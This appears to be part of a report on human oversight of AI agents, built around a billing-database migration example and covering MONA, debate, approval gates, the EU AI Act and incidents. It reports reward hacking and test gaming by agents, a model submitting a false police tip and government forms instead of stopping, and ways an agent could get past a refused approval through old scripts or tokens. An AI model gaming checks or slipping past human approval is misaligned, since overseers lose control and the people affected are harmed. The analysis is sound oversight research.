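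Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested whether software could give the approval instead of a person, using a simple grid where an agent has to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original results, ordinary training led the agent to cheat 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA with perfect approval eliminated the cheating, and the agent did the job as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. An agent that rarely gets anything done has few chances to cheat, so the lack of cheating isn't very reassuring. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and with longer runs the agent might have done the job more often or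 started to cheat.

### The case for agents whose steps people can read

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Ought credits with some of its ideas, applied similar reasoning to agents in 2023. Two systems might be equally good at moving billing services. One uses a modest model in a harness and produces a plan, tables, a script and notes that people can read. The other uses a stronger model that has learned the job end to end, and people can understand little of its intermediate work.

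Christiano argued that the readable system is safer. It takes steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so nobody has to reduce the goal to a number that the system could game. Its individual model can be weaker, which leaves less room for hidden aims. People can also see more easily what the system is doing and intervene at more points.

One objection is that better harnesses make agents more capable and attract investment, which leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Christiano accepted this drawback but argued that neglecting harnesses would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. If companies spend billions on models and only millions on the software around them, many cheap improvements will remain, and someone will make them quickly once models are stronger and there is more incentive to do so. Making some of these improvements early would slow progress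 later.

Christiano made a rough estimate that speeding up progress by one day through better agents might slow it by half a day later. A day gained later, when researchers can study powerful systems directly, might be worth twice as much as a day now, so the gain and the loss would cancel out. He leaned towards thinking the overall effect was positive, but he discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

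Critics doubted that agents would stay readable, because companies would train them end to end if that worked better. Christiano expected such training to make little difference. Later developments support the critics. According to *SWE-MILE*, agents on long software tasks are typically rewarded for the test result of the final code, and Anthropic removed the sprints from its harness when a better model no longer needed them. Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. This now looks too optimistic, because some coding agents game their tests.

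None of this refutes his comparison between equally capable systems. But a company will rarely be choosing between equally capable systems, because the end-to-end system will often be more capable.

### Dividing a judgement and arguing over it

At hour 16, the engineer has to judge whether deleting the old database is safe. One approach, called amplification, divides a question too hard for a person into smaller ones, uses models to help answer them, and combines the answers. Here the smaller questions might be which programs have read the old database in the past three months, whether each now reads the new one, and whether anyone has restored the backup. The engineer can check the answers against logs in a few minutes. Whoever divides the question still has to think of the right parts. For example, three months of logs might not show a report that runs once a year.

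*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises debate as two models arguing and a person deciding which argument is more convincing. One model might argue that the deletion is safe, and the other might answer that the annual tax report still uses the old database. The engineer then has one claim to check instead of the whole codebase. Debate could make a permission prompt far more informative, but it won't help if neither model finds the tax report, or if the engineer picks the argument that sounds better without checking it.

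These methods usually judge work that a model has already done. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often too late on long tasks, and divides up the user's decisions before the work starts. The system turns a request for a website into a tree of topics and asks simple questions about each. Users mostly choose or rank options, but they can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system revises the rest of the tree after each topic and finally writes a requirements document.

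The researchers tested it on 37 requests, with a model playing a user with a particular website in mind. The table gives the share of that website's requirements that the document met. The column without questions shows the results for ordinary coding tools, which wrote the document directly from the request.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
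|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54 per cent, which is Gemini's gain over free conversation. Free conversation was worse than asking nothing for Gemini and Claude, so asking nothing (the first column) is the fairer baseline. Against it, the gains are 39 per cent for GPT-5, 19 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Claude. The study had only one real user, a non-expert who worked through ten cases, and that user's documents also improved with more questions. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow.

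Dividing work can also make it harder to review later. After each subtask, the harness that Ma and colleagues built discards the full record of what the agent did, which keeps the context short. But if the billing company used it without a separate log, an engineer who later wanted to know why the agent chose a certain rounding rule might find only a report that the result met its contract.

### A fault that no single step contains

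At one stage of the billing move, the agent makes the new code resend a payment request if the card company doesn't answer within ten seconds. The old code did the same, and the engineer approves. At a later stage, the agent gives every request its own reference number so that the finance department can trace it. The engineer approves this too.

But the card company uses the reference number to recognise repeated requests. With the new numbering, each repeat looks like a new payment, so some customers pay twice whenever the card company is slow. Test B doesn't catch this because the test copies use a stand-in for the card company that always answers at once.

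A process label would mark both steps as correct. MONA wouldn't help either, since it removes a reward for planning harmful combinations and this combination is accidental. Checking combinations directly soon becomes too much work, because eight stages make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three.

Recording what each stage depends on is more practical. If the contract for the stage that handles repeated requests states that the reference number must stay the same, the harness can reopen that stage when a later one changes the numbering. But someone has to recognise the dependency first. Debate could help find dependencies nobody wrote down, because the opposing model needs to find only one harmful combination, which the engineer can then test. A trial with a slow card company would also expose the fault, but someone would have to think of running it.

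Sun and colleagues describe a similar case from research, in which a new method scored higher than an old one. The two had run with different search budgets, so the method itself might not explain the higher score. Each run could look fine on its own. Codex reported the problem only after the researchers added a review of whether the evidence supported the conclusion. In another case, checks on a connection to an outside service had passed, but the records contained only an old, stored response and no live request.

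Automatic reviews of this kind still miss a lot. On SpecGAP, Sun and colleagues' test with deleted requirements, the best model scored 0.56 out of 1 at identifying what was missing, even with the evidence graph.

### Corrections as training data

A checkpoint can leave a record of what the agent did and how someone responded. The record from hour 5 includes 312 invoices without a currency and the engineer's answer, and the record from hour 10 includes an instruction to leave the invoice layout alone. Companies can use such records to train the next version of the agent.

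Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that does this while people are using the agent:

1. The agent acts, and the user replies or a program returns a result.
2. A judging model reads the response and votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes the reward.
3. If the response contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint.
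4. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how the model would have answered with it. It then trains the model to answer more like that without the hint.
5. The updated model takes over without making the user wait.

In simulations with users from different professions, the agent learned each user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions. Nobody had to label anything, because the judge used ordinary replies. Such data could become plentiful, since the developers in Baumann and colleagues' study objected to nearly half of Claude Code's turns. At that rate, fewer than two million turns would produce as many objections as Lightman and colleagues had step labels, though the objections would be much less precise.

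In this way, oversight now can allow more autonomy later. Zhou and colleagues trained their questioning model with a reward that fell whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". The documents' average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when the reward also included scores for how well the documents met the requirements. The model also needed fewer exchanges to finish. Fewer questions save the user time but give them fewer chances to notice a problem. Some questions that users don't care about, such as how long to keep customers' data, may still need an answer.

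How much the company loses by no longer asking the engineer depends on what the agent learned. The agent can probably learn permanently that it shouldn't redesign things nobody mentioned. But the answer about Swiss francs applies only to one set of invoices at one company, and an agent that learned it as a general rule could assign the wrong currency to the next set.

Training an agent on approvals is riskier than training it on corrections. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved most of the dangerous commands. A company that treated those answers as rewards would train its agent to issue dangerous commands. Mistakes that tired reviewers make on one project could then affect every project that uses the model.

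Training on a checkpoint can also make it less reliable. Farquhar and colleagues liken ordinary training against a weak monitor to misusing antibiotics, because it favours whatever behaviour the monitor can't detect. The billing company could therefore keep some checks, such as the approval for deleting the database, out of the training data. For the other checks, it could record whether the engineer judged a step before or after seeing the result. Judgements made beforehand could serve as MONA's approval, but those made afterwards would bring the outcome back into the reward.

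## When human approval gives real control, and what the law asks

Even if the billing agent made a bad deletion in only one of 10,000 projects, there would be a case for asking the engineer first, because without a backup that deletion would be permanent. The company may also have to show its old tax records to the authorities. If the records disappear, someone has to answer for the loss, and it should be a person who knew what the deletion would do and could have refused it. For people who see checkpoints mainly as a way to keep control, these reasons hold however good the agent becomes.

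Another reason is that risk may grow with autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank AI systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between tools and decides whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code without human control. They compared the benefits and risks that developers, companies and journalists attribute to agents, under 14 headings such as accuracy and privacy. Risks to safety, security and privacy rose with autonomy, while efficiency could improve or suffer.

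One cause is that harmless actions can combine into a harmful one, as with the repeated payment requests and the new reference numbers. Another is that developers can block dangerous tools in advance but can't foresee the code an agent will write. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. Supporters hope that it could offset human errors, or that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

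They also recall a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems, found the error and stopped the response. Someone with only the first screen and an approval button might well have approved the response.

The paper argues from published claims and doesn't measure how much harm agents do. It also leaves unclear where coding agents belong. Its text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels doesn't mention constraints. The billing agent is therefore fully autonomous by the table, but only semi-autonomous by the text as long as it stays in its sandbox. This means a sandbox can limit an agent's autonomy without human approval. Human approval may not limit it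 at all if the person approves everything.

### What the engineer needs in order to refuse

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions all hold. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, turns them into questions that a company can test on a running system. Applied to the deletion at hour 16, they look like this:

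| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | If the engineer refuses, the database survives | Refuse a deletion on a test copy, then look for the data |
| Epistemic access | The engineer can find out what still uses the database before it is gone | Ask the engineer to name the affected systems and the way to restore them, then check the answer |
| Self-control | The engineer has time to decide, and silence doesn't count as approval | Leave the request unanswered and see what happens |
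| Fitting intentions | The engineer sees checking the deletion as part of the job and is willing to do it | Ask the engineer which risk the approval is meant to catch |

Causal power is hard to secure because a refusal has to block every route to the same result. If an engineer refuses a command to delete a database, the agent might still be able to delete it through an old maintenance script that contains the password, or through a forgotten access token like the one at PocketOS. An approval also has to expire if the agent changes the command afterwards. Otherwise, the agent may delete a different database from the one the engineer approved.

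Jarmak points out that Sterz and colleagues didn't validate their conditions empirically. The conditions are still useful for finding faults, since a gate that fails any of them gives the company a record of approval but not much control.

### An approval queue that let actions through

Jarmak built a queue for decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make. The agent could prepare an action but was supposed to wait for a person to approve it. When Jarmak audited the queue, some scripts failed open, meaning that they let actions proceed when a component they needed was missing. Commands could also run without the validation that the queue was meant to enforce. Actions could therefore run without a person's approval even though the system had an approval step.

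Another of Jarmak's systems required an agent to reproduce a bug before changing any code, but the rule stopped working whenever a particular program was missing from the machine. Both cases come from a single developer's systems, so they can't show how common such failures are. Someone who looked only at the approval screen would not have seen either fault.

Jarmak proposes that a company test a gate by trying to make it fail in an isolated copy of the system. The company removes each component the gate depends on, and tries refusals, cancellations, timeouts, expired approvals and alternative routes. It then checks what happened to the data, because the log may record a refusal that didn't stop the action. This might take the billing company an afternoon, using the test copies it already has.

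A good record can justify removing some approvals. Jarmak recommends giving an agent more authority for one kind of action at a time, since hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that it can safely change passwords. An article Jarmak cites suggests removing the approval once people accept about 95 per cent of an agent's proposals unchanged, but offers no measurements to support that figure.

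The record will usually be too short to rule out rare and permanent harm. If each deletion had a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the agent would get through 100 deletions without one about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a risk of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 30,000 deletions without a disaster. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly treat situations as possible tests, so good conduct at a known checkpoint is weaker evidence of how they would behave without it.

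Jarmak would therefore permanently require human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects. The same arithmetic applies to the engineer, who hasn't approved 30,000 deletions either. The engineer's approval is worth keeping if it adds information the agent lacks, and the company has to find out whether it does.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many laws assume that human approval gives real control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared 41 laws, bills, court rulings and other policy documents with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight that the policies assign to them.

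Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Green objects that an agency can avoid such a rule by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Fourteen emphasise that officials may use discretion, but the research suggests that people usually override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted the machine too much, judging matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate.

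The remaining seven documents ask for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers other information. Green found little evidence that these requirements work. In some studies, explaining an algorithm's recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced people's tendency to defer to automated systems but didn't remove it. Oversight is also difficult because an agency adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

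Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight protects the institution. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The chief and the suppliers had chosen to use it, and the investigators had little say in that decision.

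The billing company could do the same to its engineer by sending a one-line approval prompt at the end of a long day, then citing the approval when the tax records disappear. Jarmak argues that responsibility should go only to someone with enough authority, information, tools and time to change the outcome. The company should either give the engineer all four or hold the manager who has them responsible. Without a meaningful choice, the engineer may not even feel responsible for the approval. In an experiment from *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

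Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. Agencies would have to provide evidence that people can perform any promised oversight, and let the public review and approve the justification.

### How far the objection applies to coding agents

Green studied government decisions, many of them based on predictions. A judge can't check whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, whereas the billing engineer can check whether a program read the old database yesterday. Jarmak thinks code review may escape some of Green's criticism because a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests and delay the merge. But people don't always check when they can. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands even though the text was on the screen.

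Better procedures may help. Green accepts that people can work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an organisation can require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limit their workload, and audit a sample of the cases where they agreed. At hour 16, the prompt could first ask the engineer to list the systems that still need the old database, and then show the agent's list. The deletion would be postponed if finance's tax report appeared on only one list.

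*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer in a larger risk management system, since it can't address every danger. This partly answers Green's worry about false security. If the company has tested its backup and keeps the deletion password from the agent until the engineer approves, it will lose some time and perhaps a few records after a careless approval. If the approval is the only protection, Green's objection applies in full. Existing research doesn't settle how well human oversight works under good conditions. Even one of the studies Green cites found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of an algorithm's errors.

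### Review that comes after the harm

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, filling in a form on a police website to indicate that it might have information about the case. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

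Anyone who read the form before it went out could have stopped it. By October, Anthropic could only report it and change its procedures. The tip seems to have done little damage, but an 81-day delay would be disastrous for the billing service. At 500 customers an hour, the new code would make 972,000 charges in that time, and the staff can correct only 1,000 by hand.

Anthropic disclosed a second case at about the same time. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If an instruction was the only safeguard, withholding the model's ability to submit would have been more reliable.

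### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI. Its requirement applies to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text, which says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

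- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its name, must build in oversight measures or identify ones that the organisation using the system can apply. The measures must match the risk and the system's level of autonomy. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, but when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

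The rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products that certain EU product-safety laws already regulate, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for easing the burden on companies.

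An agent that moves a billing database probably falls outside both groups, though one that sorts job applications would probably fall within the first. The company could still use Article 14 as a checklist, but some of the requirements need preparation. If the engineer stops the agent halfway through the switch, some customers may be in both databases and be billed twice. To stop safely, the agent might have to finish the current customer, pause all charges and record where it left off. No instruction can reverse the deletion, so the company has to make a backup first or let the engineer refuse it.

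Several legal analyses give reasons to doubt that Article 14 suits agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads it as requiring a case-by-case decision about how much oversight an action needs, and finds that no existing system for enforcing rules on running agents can make that decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent has structural limits, so people also need to anticipate what it might do, for example by withholding the deletion password.

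The clause on automation bias looks particularly weak. It requires providers to help people stay aware of the bias, but an engineer who is aware of it can still approve the sixtieth prompt of the day without reading it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

### The Manchester Compact and Anthropic's objection

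On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. The immediate concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027:

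1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first aim covers both noticing a problem and being able to act on it. The second would matter in a case like Philadelphia, where the police waited 81 days to hear from Anthropic. The third is closer to Green's proposal than to a permission prompt, because someone outside the company would examine the whole arrangement. The Compact is still a proposal. It doesn't specify who should be able to step in or which actions should wait for them, and the AI Security Institute has not yet published the standards it is preparing for discussion.

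Anthropic warns against making such rules too specific. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, partly because experienced users approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they need fewer approvals, but its evidence that people rarely refuse dangerous commands supports the argument. The argument counts against a rule requiring approval for every action, which Article 14 generally doesn't impose, but it is much weaker against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions.

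Green and Anthropic agree that a person's approval may protect nobody. Anthropic wants to avoid approvals that add nothing, while Green would keep an institution from using a system until it has shown that its safeguards work. The billing company can apply Anthropic's argument to the hundreds of routine commands on the test copies and Green's to the deletion. It would then give the agent the power to delete the old database only after refusing a trial deletion and confirming that the data was still there.
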